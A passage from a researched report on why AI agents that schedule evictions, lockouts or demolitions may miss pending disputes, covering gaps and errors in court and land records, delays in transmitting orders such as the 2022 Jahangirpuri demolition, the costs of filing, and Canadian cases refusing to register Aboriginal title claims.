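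Gromis, Fellows and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating eviction prevalence across the United States*, show how large these gaps can be. They asked the courts of every state and Washington, D.C. for their electronic eviction records, and received individual cases from only 19 states and eight additional counties. Some of the other courts had not put their records into a central system, and some faced legal barriers to releasing them in bulk. The researchers then collected yearly totals from many more counties. After removing unreliable counts, they had court data covering 66.8 percent of renting households.

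To fill the gap, Gromis and colleagues bought 73.2 million records from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a commercial supplier that also collects cases by hand at courthouses. They estimated the rest with a statistical model and found an average of 3.6 million eviction filings a year from 2000 to 2018. The courts' data alone would have missed about a million of these each year.

These figures may understate what an agent can find, because an agent that needs one case at a time may be able to look it up in a county that would not release bulk data. They may also overstate it, because the 66.8 percent includes counties that supplied only yearly totals, which don't show whether anyone has sued over a particular house.

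Access to court records has probably improved since 2018, but it is still incomplete. In May 2026 the Legal Services Corporation's *Eviction Tracker* (2022) covered 1,250 counties and municipalities, while the United States has more than 3,000 counties. The Eviction Lab, a research group at Princeton University, tracks filings in places that are home to about a third of American renter households. Hartley (2026), in *Preliminary Analysis*, reports that the group recently lost access to eviction data for Greenville County, South Carolina. A developer would have to keep testing which courts' records the agent can still search.

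HUD, the federal housing department, has told Congress how it could build a national dataset of court-ordered evictions from records that states submit. Its proposal would protect the privacy of tenants and landlords, so people might be able to use the dataset to count evictions but not to look up a particular house.

### Sealed files

Some eviction cases are missing from public searches because a court has sealed them, usually to protect the tenant. Landlords look for past eviction cases when they choose tenants, and the Network for Public Health Law's *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (2025) explains that a filing is visible regardless of how the case ended. Screening companies can report it for seven years, and courts and private databases may keep it longer. Benfer's *The Scarlet E* (2026) argues that a single filing can severely limit where someone can live. In the renter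 survey by Abdelhadi and colleagues, about a quarter of movers had trouble renting because of something about their household, and 15.7 percent of that group named an eviction history.

Sealing a case hides it from an AI agent as well as from a landlord choosing tenants. Hartley found that sealed cases made the Eviction Lab's 2025 counts for Minnesota and the Las Vegas area lower than the courts' own counts. The Eviction Lab collects these records every month, and an AI agent making a single search would be no more able to notice that some were missing.

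Sealing may do little damage in an ordinary eviction, because the landlord is a party to the case and should be able to get the file, but it does more when the user was not a party. Suppose an earlier holder of the company's deed tried to evict the woman in the lockout example and lost because the judge doubted the signature. The court then sealed the file so that future landlords would not hold the case against her. When the company's agent searches court records before the next lockout, it does not find the case, which is the best evidence in her favour.

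Domestic abuse protection orders raise the same problem with more at stake. Such an order can let one partner stay in the home and keep the other out, even if the excluded partner owns it. Federal law bars states from publishing information about a protection order online if that would probably reveal the protected person's identity or location, and Minnesota keeps these cases off its website once the respondent has received the order. If an excluded partner who owns the home asks an AI agent to have the locks changed, the land record will confirm their ownership, and the online docket will show no order.

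Opening all these files to AI agents could harm tenants and abuse victims. A landlord whose agent could search sealed evictions before a lockout could use the same access to reject applicants, and an abuser could use it to find someone who had moved away. A Missouri rule suggests a compromise. Until a court there issues a full protection order, a remote user can find the case only by entering its exact number. If courts did the same for sealed evictions, an agent could confirm a case that the occupant had told it about, but a landlord could not look up an applicant by name. However, someone would first have to ask the occupant about the case.

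### Wrong and incomplete entries

An agent may find the right court file and still be misled by it. Porton, Gromis and Desmond's *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021) examined more than 3.6 million eviction records from courts in 12 states. On average, 22 percent of the records were ambiguous about how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's eviction history. According to NLIHC's *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020), the researchers identified types of error and ambiguity and measured how often each occurred and how it affected eviction rates.

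If a record is ambiguous, the agent should answer "cannot tell" and ask the manager for the judgment. A false record is more dangerous. If a clerk has entered a judgment for the landlord in a case that the judge dismissed, the agent may book a lockout that no court authorised. The 22 percent figure includes both ambiguous and false records, so it is not the rate at which an agent would make that mistake. It also covers only eviction records, and the error rate for stays or notices of pending litigation could be quite different.

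Court records still often omit the outcome of a case. GAO's *Evictions* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, warns that eviction data may not include the result. The Legal Services Corporation's *New eviction report reveals how local laws shape who stays housed* said in April 2026 that court records rarely track how cases turn out for tenants. The National Center for State Courts' *FAQ* adds that online civil records are not official and may differ from the court's own file. An agent should therefore confirm an important entry with the clerk if anything about it looks odd.

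Even accurate court records can mislead when a landlord has filed repeatedly against the same tenant. In 2018, a Maryland landlord could file an eviction case as soon as the rent was late, without prior notice, for $15 to $25. A tenant who promptly paid what was due could stay. Gromis and colleagues found that Maryland landlords filed almost 70 cases that year for every 100 renting households, and that 57.4 percent of the cases were repeat filings against the same household. An AI agent could find five cases with the same landlord, tenant and address, four of which had ended when the tenant paid, and would have to work out which one the property manager was relying on.

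Gromis and Desmond also point out that some tenants lose in court but then negotiate with the landlord and keep their homes. The docket then shows a valid judgment and no challenge to it. The agreement that should stop the lockout may exist only in a few text messages or, like the North Carolina rent deal, in emails. An agent with access to the manager's messages should therefore search them too.

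### Disputes in another forum

Sometimes a good record exists, but under another name or in another institution. In the 2017 survey, 5 percent of forced moves followed a foreclosure on the landlord's property. Those disputes were between the landlord and a lender, so a search for the tenant's name could easily have missed them. The agent should search for the owner's name too.

Another 3.2 percent of forced moves followed the condemnation of a building. A city official may condemn a building without going to court, and the owner may have to appeal to a municipal board, just as owners in Delhi appealed their demolition orders to a tribunal. An agent preparing a demolition would need to search the records of that board or tribunal, if it publishes any. Appeals within the ordinary courts can be just as hard to find. Utah's free appeals site accepts only a case number, so an agent that had only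 the woman's name and address could not use it to find out that an appeal court had stayed her eviction.

Customary land disputes can leave even less to search. When a chief or village council decides who may use a piece of land, the hearing may be oral and the result may never be written down. The land may also be unregistered. A company could hold a clean government lease over fields that two families have disputed for years, and its agent could search the records of every national court without finding either family.

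International bodies issue written decisions, but these reach local records only indirectly. The European Court of Human Rights can tell a government to delay an eviction or other act while the court considers a complaint, and UN committees that hear complaints from individuals can make similar requests. The European Court treats its measures as binding, but some governments do not accept that the UN committees' requests are. Both go to the government, not to the landlord, and will appear on the eviction docket only if an official or the tenant's lawyer brings them to the local judge. Even in Brazil, which has a national channel for court orders, a UN committee's request would presumably have to become a Brazilian court order before an agent could find it in the land record.

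## Delay between an order, its record and the person enforcing

A dispute that reaches a searchable record takes time to appear there. If a judge stays the eviction in the lockout example at 11 a.m. and the clerk enters the order at 4 p.m., an agent that searches at noon will not find the order, even though the company has lost its right to go ahead. How often this happens depends on how long orders take to appear and how early the agent searches.

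### Four intervals

The delay has four parts: from the start of a dispute to the filing of a case, from a filing or ruling to its entry on the docket, from the docket entry to the update of the land record, and from an order to the moment it reaches the person enforcing it on site, such as a locksmith or bulldozer driver.

The woman in the house may first hear of the company's deed when a lockout notice appears on her door. She then has to find a lawyer, who has to draft the papers. An agent that searches before they are filed will correctly report that there is no case. A longer notice period would give her more time to file, which a faster docket would not.

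The delay between an order and its docket entry can be short. Registry officers told ThePrint, for *Was there delay in transmitting SC order in Jahangirpuri case?*, that a court master at the Supreme Court of India, the official who records the day's proceedings, usually finalises the morning's orders between 1 and 2 pm and the afternoon's after 4 pm, and uploads them by the end of the day. Final judgments take longer because judges have to sign them. Two lists on the court's website provide a rough check. In one, staff uploaded several rulings dated 21 August 2026 between 12:35 and 17:31 the same day. In the other, rulings dated Friday 29 May 2026 went up on Saturday afternoon. These are a handful of entries from one well-resourced court, and a county court with a paper file could be much slower.

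A court case often appears in the land record only if the claimant records a notice, which may happen the same afternoon or never. Even in Brazil, where courts send their orders to the registries, officers have ten working days to act. A search of the property's record could therefore miss a two-week-old order unless it also covers provisional entries.

American title insurers deal with a similar problem when property changes hands. A lien or a notice of pending litigation can arise in what they call the gap, the period between the date their search of the land record covers and the later recording of the buyer's deed. Insurers commonly search again shortly before the sale closes and cover the buyer against what turns up in the gap, often after the seller has promised to repay them for anything the seller caused. This works because a buyer's loss is mostly money. An agent can copy the second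 search, but the woman in the house would lose the use of her home, and the company's insurer owes her nothing.

A court order can take days to reach the site where it will be enforced, even when nobody disputes it. Parties to a case in India's Supreme Court usually receive daily orders by post, which takes two to three days, though the registry also emails them if it has an address. On 8 July 2021 the Court granted bail to 13 convicts in a jail in Agra, but the jail released them only 96 hours later, according to The Leaflet's *SC directs states to implement FASTER system to enable electronic transmission*. A demolition crew can tear down a street in far less time than that.

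### Jahangirpuri by the clock

On 16 April 2022, violence broke out during a Hindu procession in Jahangirpuri, a neighbourhood of Delhi. The head of the governing party's Delhi branch then wrote to the North Delhi Municipal Corporation about illegal buildings belonging to rioters, and the corporation announced a demolition drive. Dushyant Dave, a lawyer for people challenging the drive, said that a notice issued on 19 April scheduled it to start at 2 pm the next day, but that the bulldozers arrived at 9 am.

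At 11 am a bench led by the Chief Justice of India, N.V. Ramana, ordered the corporation to maintain the status quo, meaning to leave everything as it stood. M.R. Shamshad, another lawyer for the petitioners, sent the mayor a WhatsApp message. At 11:20 an email about the order went to the mayor, the police commissioner and the city's chief secretary. The bulldozers kept working, and officials said they had no written order. The petitioners' lawyers replied that the order was all over television and that nobody needed to wait for a written copy.

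Dave returned to the Chief Justice's courtroom at 12:15 and complained that the demolition was continuing. The bench told the registrar to inform the authorities, and the work stopped at around 12:30, according to Newslaundry's *Jahangirpuri demolition drive continues, despite email on SC order sent to NDMC*. By then the bulldozers had torn down several shops, some temporary structures, parts of houses and the outer gate of a mosque.

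The table lists these events beside the likely result of a docket search. The right-hand column is an inference from the registry's usual routine, because nobody seems to have published the times of that day's docket entries.

| Time | In Jahangirpuri and in court | Likely result of a docket search |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Bulldozers arrive, by Dave's account | At most a new petition |
| 11:00 | The bench orders the status quo | At most a petition, with no order |
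| 11:20 | Email goes to the mayor, police and chief secretary | The same |
| 12:15 | Dave returns to court while the demolition continues | Probably the same |
| 12:30 | Demolition stops | The order, if the court master finalised it early |
| 14:00 | Start time in the notice | Probably the order |

The corporation started five hours before the time in its notice. If it had waited, a search just before the start would probably have found the order. An agent should therefore run its last search just before enforcement actually begins, whatever time was scheduled. If a manager moves a lockout from the afternoon to the morning, the agent has to search again before the locksmith leaves.

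Even a perfect search at 9 am would have found no order, because the judges had not yet made one. If a demolition lasts several hours, the search has to be repeated, and the agent has to be able to reach someone who can stop the machines, which is harder than cancelling a booking.

The 11:20 email is harder to handle. It came from the opposing side and probably could not be confirmed on the docket for another couple of hours. An agent that accepted only docket entries would have reported "no order found" and let the demolition continue, as the officials did. The agent should have reported that it could not tell whether there was an order, and paused. An occupant could invent an order to gain time, but the pause would be short because the agent could check the docket again that afternoon and evening. A lawyer who invented a Supreme Court order for a few hours' delay would also risk their career.

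### FASTER and the stay that nobody on site can see

India had launched a system to address this kind of delay about three weeks earlier. FASTER (Fast and Secured Transmission of Electronic Records) sends authenticated copies of court orders over a secure electronic channel. Ramana had asked why courts were still looking to the skies for pigeons to deliver their orders when the Supreme Court of India (2021) took up the Agra case, which led to FASTER. The court acted on its own initiative after The Hindu reported on the 13 prisoners.

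FASTER has formally covered stays from the start. A 2022 Delhi High Court circular says that the Supreme Court's direction of September 2021 applied to interim orders, stay orders, bail orders and records of proceedings. Indian Law Watch gave much the same list when the system launched. But the circular also says that no rules yet existed for FASTER, and it only told everyone concerned to comply. ThePrint's account of the morning in Jahangirpuri mentions a WhatsApp message, an email and a call on the registrar, but no transmission through FASTER.

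In practice, FASTER seems designed for prisons. Calcutta High Court's *Standard Operating Procedure for FASTER Cell, High Court at Calcutta* tells staff to record the jail and the lower court and use those details to look up the recipients' addresses. It has no step for finding a municipal engineer or a land office. In March 2024 the Supreme Court of India (2024) ordered jail superintendents to check for FASTER emails every morning and evening, but it gave no such instruction to demolition officers. IAS Gyan's *e-SCR*, a page from an exam-coaching company, describes a newer version, FASTER 2.0, as a portal for orders that release prisoners. The High Court of Sikkim (2025) published a statement of the orders it had received through FASTER in July 2025, so the system is still running. FASTER can carry a stay of demolition, but its published procedures do not ensure that a copy reaches the official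 in charge of the demolition.

An order sent quickly may still be received late. In a bail case published by Supreme Court Cases, the registry sent the order electronically at once, but the jail counted it as received only when the paper copy came on 6 October 2020. The order required the jail to produce the prisoner before the trial court within three days. When he applied to that court later in the month, it returned his application because the time had run out, and he stayed in custody. The Supreme Court explained that it had set the three days to speed up his release, not to limit how long the order lasted. An AI agent that read a late order literally could also wrongly treat it as expired.

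Twice-daily checks would also have been too slow in Jahangirpuri. A municipal officer who read the inbox at 9 am and in the evening would have found the 11 am order hours after the demolition ended. An AI agent could watch an inbox continuously at little cost, but the court would need to know the address.

### The 2024 rules on demolition

Faster delivery of court orders doesn't help people who have had no time to sue. The Supreme Court of India addressed this problem in November 2024 in *In Re: Directions in the Matter of Demolition of Structures*, a case pending since 2022. Justices Gavai and Viswanathan held that officials may not demolish a house just because someone who lives there is accused of a crime, and they set out a procedure for removing unauthorised buildings.

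Before a demolition, officials must send the owner or occupier a notice by registered post and fix a copy to the building. The notice must state the violation and the hearing date. The recipient has at least 15 days from receipt to respond, or longer if local law allows it. After the hearing, the official must issue a written order explaining why demolition is the only option, then wait another 15 days after the owner receives it. The demolition may go ahead only if no court or appeal body has stayed it. The whole process takes at least about a month.

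The judgment also creates records that an agent could check. As soon as officials serve the notice, they must email the head of the district administration, whose office replies automatically. The judges wanted this to prevent backdating, and a time-stamped reply is harder to forge than the date on a letter. Each local authority had three months to set up an online portal with the notice, the owner's reply and the final order.

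The portal would let an agent check for the notice a city must post whether or not the owner objects, whereas a court docket shows nothing until somebody sues. If a city asks an agent to schedule a demolition and the portal shows no notice, the agent has a reason to pause even though there is no lawsuit.

Supreme Court Observer's *Bulldozer demolitions remind of a "lawless, ruthless state of affairs"* (2024) says that the second 15 days run from the date of the final order, but under the judgment they run from the date the order is received. If the order took three days to arrive, an AI agent that relied on the summary would approve the demolition three days too soon.

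The rules have two large exceptions. They do not apply to unauthorised structures in public places, such as a road, a footpath, or land beside a railway or a body of water, or to demolitions ordered by a court. The corporation in Jahangirpuri called its drive an encroachment removal, so it could have claimed the first exception for any stall in the street. The two sides often dispute whether the land is public, and if an agent accepted the city's description, the party that wants to demolish would decide whether the protection applies.

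Even under the exception for court-ordered demolitions, a court may require notice. In May 2025 the Supreme Court of India (2025) directed the Delhi Development Authority to act against unauthorised structures on part of a site, but only after serving at least 15 days' notice. An agent that found a court order for demolition would still have to check whether the order required notice.

### What officials did next

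Officials who break the 2024 rules risk contempt proceedings, prosecution and damages, and may have to pay personally to restore the property. There is little evidence on whether they comply, and what exists is discouraging. Sabrang India's *When the Rule of the Bulldozer Outpaces the Rule of Law* (2025) reviews demolitions in the year after the judgment. Residents in Nagpur said they had 24 hours' notice. In several Delhi settlements, residents said the city's sworn statements referred to notices that nobody had served on them. Other families reported notices that arrived the night before the demolition, or after the machines had arrived.

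Sabrang India campaigns against these demolitions, and its review collects disputed cases, not a sample of all demolitions. Some of these cases may fall under the exceptions. For example, the clearance around Chandola Lake in Ahmedabad followed a High Court judgment about reclaiming the lake. The review covers notices and hearings but does not report whether cities built their portals. An agent would have to test each city's portal before treating a missing notice as meaningful, because an empty portal may only mean that the city never uses it.

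Court remedies have come late. Sabrang India reports that the Supreme Court awarded six residents of Prayagraj, a city in northern India, one million rupees each, years after officials had demolished their homes. In its judgment of 1 April 2025, the Court quoted its new notice rules but noted that it had set them only after the demolition (Supreme Court of India, 2025).

Some officials have answered a contempt claim by saying they did not know about the 2024 judgment. The High Court of Madhya Pradesh accepted this as one of its reasons for dismissing a case brought by Imroz Khan. On 16 July 2026, three judges of the Supreme Court of India called that premise erroneous and set the dismissal aside in *Imroz Khan Versus Sudhir Kumar & Anr* (2026). They didn't explain why, but the 2024 judgment had told every state government to send circulars about the rules to district magistrates and local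 authorities, which made ignorance a weak defence.

Khan's case is still undecided. The Supreme Court sent it back to the High Court to decide whether the property was private or public, whether the building was authorised, and, if it was not, whether officials had followed the procedure. It asked the High Court to decide within three months if possible.

The same day, the judges transferred most of the other contempt cases about demolitions to the High Courts. Their order disposes of the petitions "as transferred" but keeps the Supreme Court's interim protection in force while the High Courts consider the cases, unless a High Court changes it. An AI agent that saw "disposed of" on the Supreme Court's docket could wrongly conclude that a building had lost its protection. The passage continuing the protection is several paragraphs earlier in the same order, and any later change will appear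 on a High Court's docket.

### How much a delay costs

A developer can estimate how often delay will cause an agent to miss a stay. The estimate depends mainly on the period in which a judge could grant a stay that the agent's last search would not show. This period equals the time from the search to the enforcement plus the time an order takes to appear in the record. If the agent searches three days before a lockout and orders take two days to appear, the agent will miss any stay granted in the five days before the lockout.

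Suppose that in the days before enforcement, stays arrive at a steady rate of 2 percent a day. This figure is made up for illustration. The chance that at least one stay arrives during the exposed time is:

> chance of a missed stay = 1 − exp(−rate × exposed time)

If the exposed time is divided into many short moments, the chance of no stay in each is slightly below one. Multiplying those chances gives the chance of no stay at all, exp(−rate × exposed time), and subtracting that from one gives the chance of at least one stay. With a rate of 0.02 stays a day and five exposed days, that chance is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent.

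| Last search | Lag in the record | Exposed time | Chance of a missed stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days early | Two days | 5 days | 9.5% |
| Three days early | One hour | 3 days and 1 hour | 5.9% |
| At the last moment | Two days | 2 days | 3.9% |
| At the last moment | One hour | 1 hour | 0.08% |

The agent would miss a stay in about 95 of 1,000 lockouts if it searches early and the record is slow, and in fewer than one if it searches late and the record is fast. A fast record alone helps less than one might expect, because searching three days early loses most of the benefit. The developer can move the search later without anyone's permission, which cuts the misses by more than half even if the court changes nothing.

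These percentages are shares of all lockouts, not of all stays. They do not measure wrongful lockouts directly, because the woman's lawyer may phone the sheriff in time to prevent one. The formula also assumes that every order appears after the same delay, that the agent recognises it, and that the stay is still in force on the day of the lockout. If a clerk never enters the order, even a feed with a one-hour delay will miss it.

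The assumption of a steady rate is the least realistic. At 2 percent a day, a judge would grant a stay in about 45 percent of cases within a month, which is far too many for ordinary evictions, so the rate could only describe the last few days. It probably also rises during those days, because people go to court when they see the bulldozer or the date of the sale. A developer can allow for this by replacing rate × exposed time with the sum of the daily rates over the exposed time. If the rate were 2 percent on most days but 20 percent on the last, a last-moment search with a two-day lag would miss a stay in about 20 percent of cases instead of 3.9 percent. A one-hour lag would reduce that to about 0.8 percent.

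For a demolition, the exposed time lasts until the last wall comes down. At Jahangirpuri, the judges made their order two hours after the bulldozers arrived, and the demolition continued for about another hour and a half.

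## Claimants who cannot afford to file and claims the register will not accept

Searching later and recording orders sooner help only people who have already gone to court. If an occupant has a good claim but cannot pay for a lawsuit, there is no case for an agent to find. Some communities have sued for their land, but the land office refuses to record the claim. The docket then shows an open case, while the land record shows an owner whom nobody seems to have challenged.

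### What it costs to get onto a docket

Suppose the woman in the lockout example is certain that she never signed the company's deed. Before an agent can find her claim, she has to learn which court hears title disputes, draft a complaint, pay the filing fee or ask the court to waive it, and have someone serve the papers on the company. If she wants an injunction, she may also have to pay for the handwriting expert and post a bond.

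People in her position have no general right to a free lawyer in American civil cases, although some cities and states provide lawyers for tenants facing eviction. A chatbot can draft the complaint, but she would still need a way to pay the expert and get to court, which was part of the problem for the tenants in *In re Jennings*.

If she never responds to the eviction case, the company can get a default judgment. The judgment doesn't show why she never answered. She may have had no defence, she may have been unable to miss a shift at work, or the papers may have gone to the wrong address. An agent could easily mistake this for the safest kind of record, since it shows a judgment for possession and no answer, appeal or stay.

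The docket usually shows whether a judgment came by default, and the file often contains a sworn statement of how the tenant was served. An agent should read that statement before it helps with the lockout. If the address is wrong, the agent can ask the manager about it. A default alone is a poor reason to pause, because many tenants who owe rent never contest the case.

Cost also affects whom the check protects. Suppose 200 occupants have equally good claims, but only half can afford a lawyer. If 60 of the richer half and 10 of the poorer half sue in time, an agent that pauses for every suit protects six times as many richer occupants as poorer ones. These numbers are invented, but protection would be unequal wherever money affects who files. Better searching would not fix this. An agent that found only 90 percent of the suits would protect 54 richer occupants and nine poorer ones, so finding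 the rest would protect six more richer occupants and one more poorer one.

### Inherited land in a dead owner's name

Some families would struggle to prove their claim even with a lawyer, because the land record still lists a relative who died long ago as the owner. This happens when nobody opens a probate case, the court process that identifies the heirs and transfers the property to them. In many American states the heirs become owners anyway, and lawyers call family land held this way heirs' property.

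Suppose the woman's grandmother owned the house and died without a will, leaving four children who each inherited a quarter. One of them, the woman's mother, then died and left three children. If no spouse inherited a share, the woman owns one-twelfth of the house. After another generation there could be dozens of owners, including some who have never seen it.

The company only has to produce its deed, but she can sue only if she shows standing, a legal stake of her own in the dispute. She would need to prove that her grandmother owned the house, that her grandmother and mother are dead, and that she is descended from them. That may take birth and death certificates from several places and perhaps two late probate cases. The court may also require her to notify every other heir, because a ruling on title would affect them too.

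An agent that searched the land record for the woman's name would find nothing. If it searched by parcel, it might find the grandmother as the last owner before the company. If the company bought from a cousin, its deed may look like an ordinary deed to the whole house, but the cousin could sell only their own share. Each co-owner generally has a right to occupy the whole property, so the company could ask a court to divide or sell the house but could not simply evict her.

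The agent can detect this problem without waiting for a lawsuit by checking whether the person who sold to the company is the last recorded owner and, if not, whether a probate order or another deed connects the two. If nothing connects them, the agent only has to ask the manager how the cousin came to own the house. The company's deed may still be valid, and the agent does not have to decide who inherited.

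### Ashok Vihar and the families without a stay

On 16 June 2025 the Delhi Development Authority (DDA), a public agency that manages land in the city, demolished more than 300 homes in a slum in the Ashok Vihar area. The AIDEM's *Bulldozer Spree* (2025), which draws heavily on other press reports, quotes the DDA's spokesperson as saying, "We respected all High Court stay orders." The DDA also said it had cleared only the homes of people who had already received a new flat or did not qualify for one.

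The authority counted 1,078 families who had moved into flats on the same site and 567 households that were ineligible. A relative of one evicted resident said that more than 500 families still had no shelter. Her figure is rough and comes from one side of the dispute, but it is close to the authority's count of ineligible households. The two sides mainly disagree about whether those households deserved flats.

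An agent that paused only for stays would have left the protected homes alone and approved the rest, which is what the authority says it did. The check would have given the 567 households no added protection, because officials say they were already applying it.

Many of these families were disputing their eligibility for a flat, not ownership of the land. To qualify, residents had to appear on voter rolls from 2012 to 2015 and hold at least one of twelve documents, such as a ration card or an electricity bill. People living on upper floors without separate papers did not qualify. Nine families contested their rejection and later received flats, so officials got some decisions wrong at first. If those families complained to the housing agency instead of a court, no docket would have listed their complaints.

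An agent working for the authority could have asked for the list of rejected households and any objections still open. That would have protected families waiting for an answer, but not a family that had never objected, perhaps because it still lacked the papers it had needed to qualify.

Residents elsewhere had little time to get a stay. The authority said it issued notices at Bhoomiheen Camp, in south-east Delhi, on 9 June 2025, giving people three days to leave. According to The AIDEM, the demolition began at around 5 am on 11 June. The authority pointed out that no stay was in effect, but because residents had only about two days' notice, the lack of a stay is little evidence of whether they had grounds for one.

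At Madrasi Camp, which officials cleared on 1 June, the most relevant court record an agent would have found was a High Court order requiring the demolition because of flood risk. Of the camp's 370 families, 215 eventually received flats, and the other 155 had no stay against the demolition.

Claimants who do reach a court are not guaranteed protection either. On 17 June the Supreme Court of India gave a trust seven days' protection for a shrine in Thane, near Mumbai, after its senior advocate argued that the High Court had overlooked the dismissal of a related lawsuit. The same day, other judges of the Court refused to stop the demolition of 17 buildings in Thane, although a flat buyer said that more than 400 families would lose their homes. The judges had reasons to treat the cases differently, because the builders of the 17 buildings had no approvals and did not own the land.

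### When a whole community has to pay

The Nuchatlaht First Nation, on the west coast of Canada, had fewer than 200 members in 2017, when it sued for title to part of Nootka Island. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) reports that the slow pace and cost of treaty negotiations had frustrated the nation. An agent that searched court dockets in 2016 would not have found this case, although the Nuchatlaht were already pursuing the dispute in negotiations.

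The Nuchatlaht trial took 58 days. The nation says the trial was so short largely because it claimed only unoccupied Crown land (land the government holds). The Cowichan Tribes' claim included privately owned land, and its trial ran for more than 500 days. A small nation therefore has a financial reason to leave private land out of its lawsuit, whatever it believes about who owns that land.

Courts can sometimes reduce this burden. In *British Columbia (Minister of Forests) v Okanagan Indian Band* (2003), bands that claimed title to land and were challenging logging restrictions asked for a protective costs order, which limits how much of a case's expense falls on one side. But someone has to pay a lawyer to ask for the order.

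### A right older than the register

A land office may refuse to record a lawsuit even when the claimant has paid to bring it. The clearest examples come from Canada and concern Aboriginal title, a right to land based on an Indigenous people's occupation of it before Britain claimed sovereignty. According to the Court of King's Bench of New Brunswick's summary of the leading cases, the title gives a group exclusive use of the land and its economic benefits. The group holds the title collectively, can sell it only to the Crown, and must preserve the land's value for later generations. Ordinary full ownership, called fee simple, comes from a Crown grant.

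Several of the disputes below involve a Torrens register, in which the government certifies and guarantees the ownership of each parcel. Registrars rank interests by registration date. Aboriginal title is older than any register and almost impossible to transfer, so registrars doubted that they could record it, or even a warning that someone had claimed it.

In 1973, a registrar in the Northwest Territories asked a court whether he had to accept a caveat from sixteen chiefs who claimed an interest in about 400,000 square miles of land. Justice Morrow ruled that the chiefs could file it. While the filing was on hold, an order of the Supreme Court of the Northwest Territories (1973) required the registrar to keep a list of every dealing in the land that reached his office, though the list did not block those dealings. If the ruling was upheld, the chiefs would receive a certified copy of the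 list and could use it to claim damages from the governments.

The ruling was overturned on appeal. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Paulette et al. v. The Queen* (1976), reported in 1977, Chief Justice Laskin held that nobody could file a caveat against Crown land never granted to a private owner. The statute required the registrar to note a caveat on the certificate of title, and this land had no certificates. Alberta and Saskatchewan had passed laws that expressly allowed such caveats, but Parliament had not done so for the Territories.

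Laskin was satisfied that "ordinary ingenuity" could produce an index of claims to ungranted land, but the statute did not allow those claims to be filed. A modern database would not remove that obstacle. Under his ruling, the chiefs could not file a caveat before the Crown granted the land, yet they appeared to accept that an unqualified grant to someone else would end their claim to it. Laskin noted that they could still pursue the Crown in another way, and the Court did not decide whether they had rights in the land.

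### *Uukw* and *Skeetchestn*

In 1984, chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en sued British Columbia for recognition of their rights over a large territory. They then tried to register a certificate of pending litigation (at that time called a certificate of lis pendens) against 2,069 lots of Crown land. The registrar refused, but a judge overruled him, reasoning that the chiefs wanted to register only the existence of their claim, not the title itself.

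The British Columbia Court of Appeal's *Uukw et al. v. R. in Right of British Columbia* (1987) reversed that decision. The statute let anyone "claiming an estate or interest in land" register a certificate, and did not require the interest itself to be registrable. But another section gave a claimant who won the case priority when registering the title, and Justice Macdonald reasoned that the certificate existed to reserve that priority. Aboriginal title, he wrote, "can have no place in a Torrens system". The chiefs could sell their title only to the Crown, so the registrar could never register it as a marketable title, and a certificate would have no priority to reserve.

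Macdonald's argument is strong if a certificate's main purpose is to secure priority. But a certificate also serves as a warning, and a buyer or a logging company would want to know about the lawsuit whether or not the chiefs could later register their title. The judge he overruled had relied on this simpler purpose, which is also the one that matters to an AI agent. The lawsuit continued and, in 1997, produced *Delgamuukw*, the Supreme Court of Canada's leading judgment on Aboriginal title. The Court of Appeal had declared the certificates void ten years earlier, so they could not have warned anyone who searched those lots.

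*Uukw* concerned Crown land. The next case concerned private land, about 1,000 acres held in fee simple at Six Mile Ranch, near Kamloops, which a company called Kamlands wanted to develop. AMMSA's *Delgamuukw ignored, appeal filed* reports that the Skeetchestn band regarded the ranch as part of its traditional territory. The registrar refused to record the band's claim, and the British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Skeetchestn Indian Band and Secwepemc Aboriginal Nation v. Registrar of Land Titles* (2000).

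The appeal judges reasoned that the legislature had designed the register for interests that come from the Crown, which Aboriginal title does not. The trial judge had said the same objection applied to a caveat. An agent checking Six Mile Ranch could therefore have searched for both types of entry and found neither, even though the developer, the registrar and the band all knew about the dispute.

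In a 1995 Saskatchewan appeal, two of the three judges said that some interests derived from Aboriginal title might be compatible with a land register. They still held that the registrar could refuse the caveats at issue.

### 5,028 parcels in New Brunswick

In 2021 six Wolastoqey First Nations sued for a declaration of Aboriginal title to more than half of New Brunswick. According to the Court of King's Bench of New Brunswick, their claim listed about 16,500 parcels, and groups of companies, mostly in forestry, owned 5,028 of them. The nations sought certificates of pending litigation on those 5,028.

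Fasken's *New Brunswick Court of Appeal finds Aboriginal title cannot co-exist* (2026) gives a much larger total, 283,204 parcels. The two counts probably measure different things. The Wolastoqey Nation's *Wolastoqey Response* (2025) explains that the nations wanted a declaration covering their whole territory, but the return of only certain parcels. An agent that searched the claim for a parcel number could therefore miss a parcel inside the territory but not on the list, so it would also have to read the map attached to the claim.

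Three of the company groups asked the court to strike out the request for certificates, and Justice Gregory granted the motion in February 2024. She accepted "unequivocally" that Aboriginal title is an interest in land, but she had to decide whether the registration statutes used that term to include it. Both statutes apply to the creation or transfer of interests in land. Aboriginal title existed before the Crown, so no deed creates it, and its holders can transfer it only to the Crown. She concluded that the legislature had not meant to include Aboriginal title, and left it to the legislature to make any change.

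The nations argued that the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Tsilhqot'in*, which declared title to more than 1,700 square kilometres, had made the older cases obsolete. Gregory disagreed because the decision had not changed the purpose of a land register. She cited the "mirror principle", under which the register should reflect every fact that matters to a title, so that buyers don't have to look elsewhere. That principle can support either side. Including claims that no registrar could turn into a marketable title would make the register harder to use, but a register that omits a lawsuit over half the province does not reflect every fact that matters to a title.

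The nations had also asked for substitute forms of notice, because they worried that someone who bought without notice would have a defence against their claim. One, which Gregory called a certificate "by another name", was a court order registered against some of the parcels. The others would have had the companies tell prospective buyers and lenders about the lawsuit.

Gregory refused these requests too. The nations had conceded that the companies were not liable for any wrong, and she thought it too burdensome to make them spend years handing out a claim of more than 500 pages. She observed that a sensible company would disclose the suit anyway to protect itself from later liability, but this would leave the company to choose what to say.

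### An open case and a clear land record

Her ruling removed the certificates but did not end the lawsuit. Suppose one of the companies asks an agent to arrange to have a man removed from a cabin on one of the 5,028 parcels. He says he is Wolastoqey and has a right to be there. The land record lists the company as owner and shows no certificate. Searching the docket for the man's name also turns up nothing, because the plaintiffs are six nations, not their individual members. The agent would find the suit by searching for the company, or by looking for the parcel number in the hundreds of pages attached to the claim.

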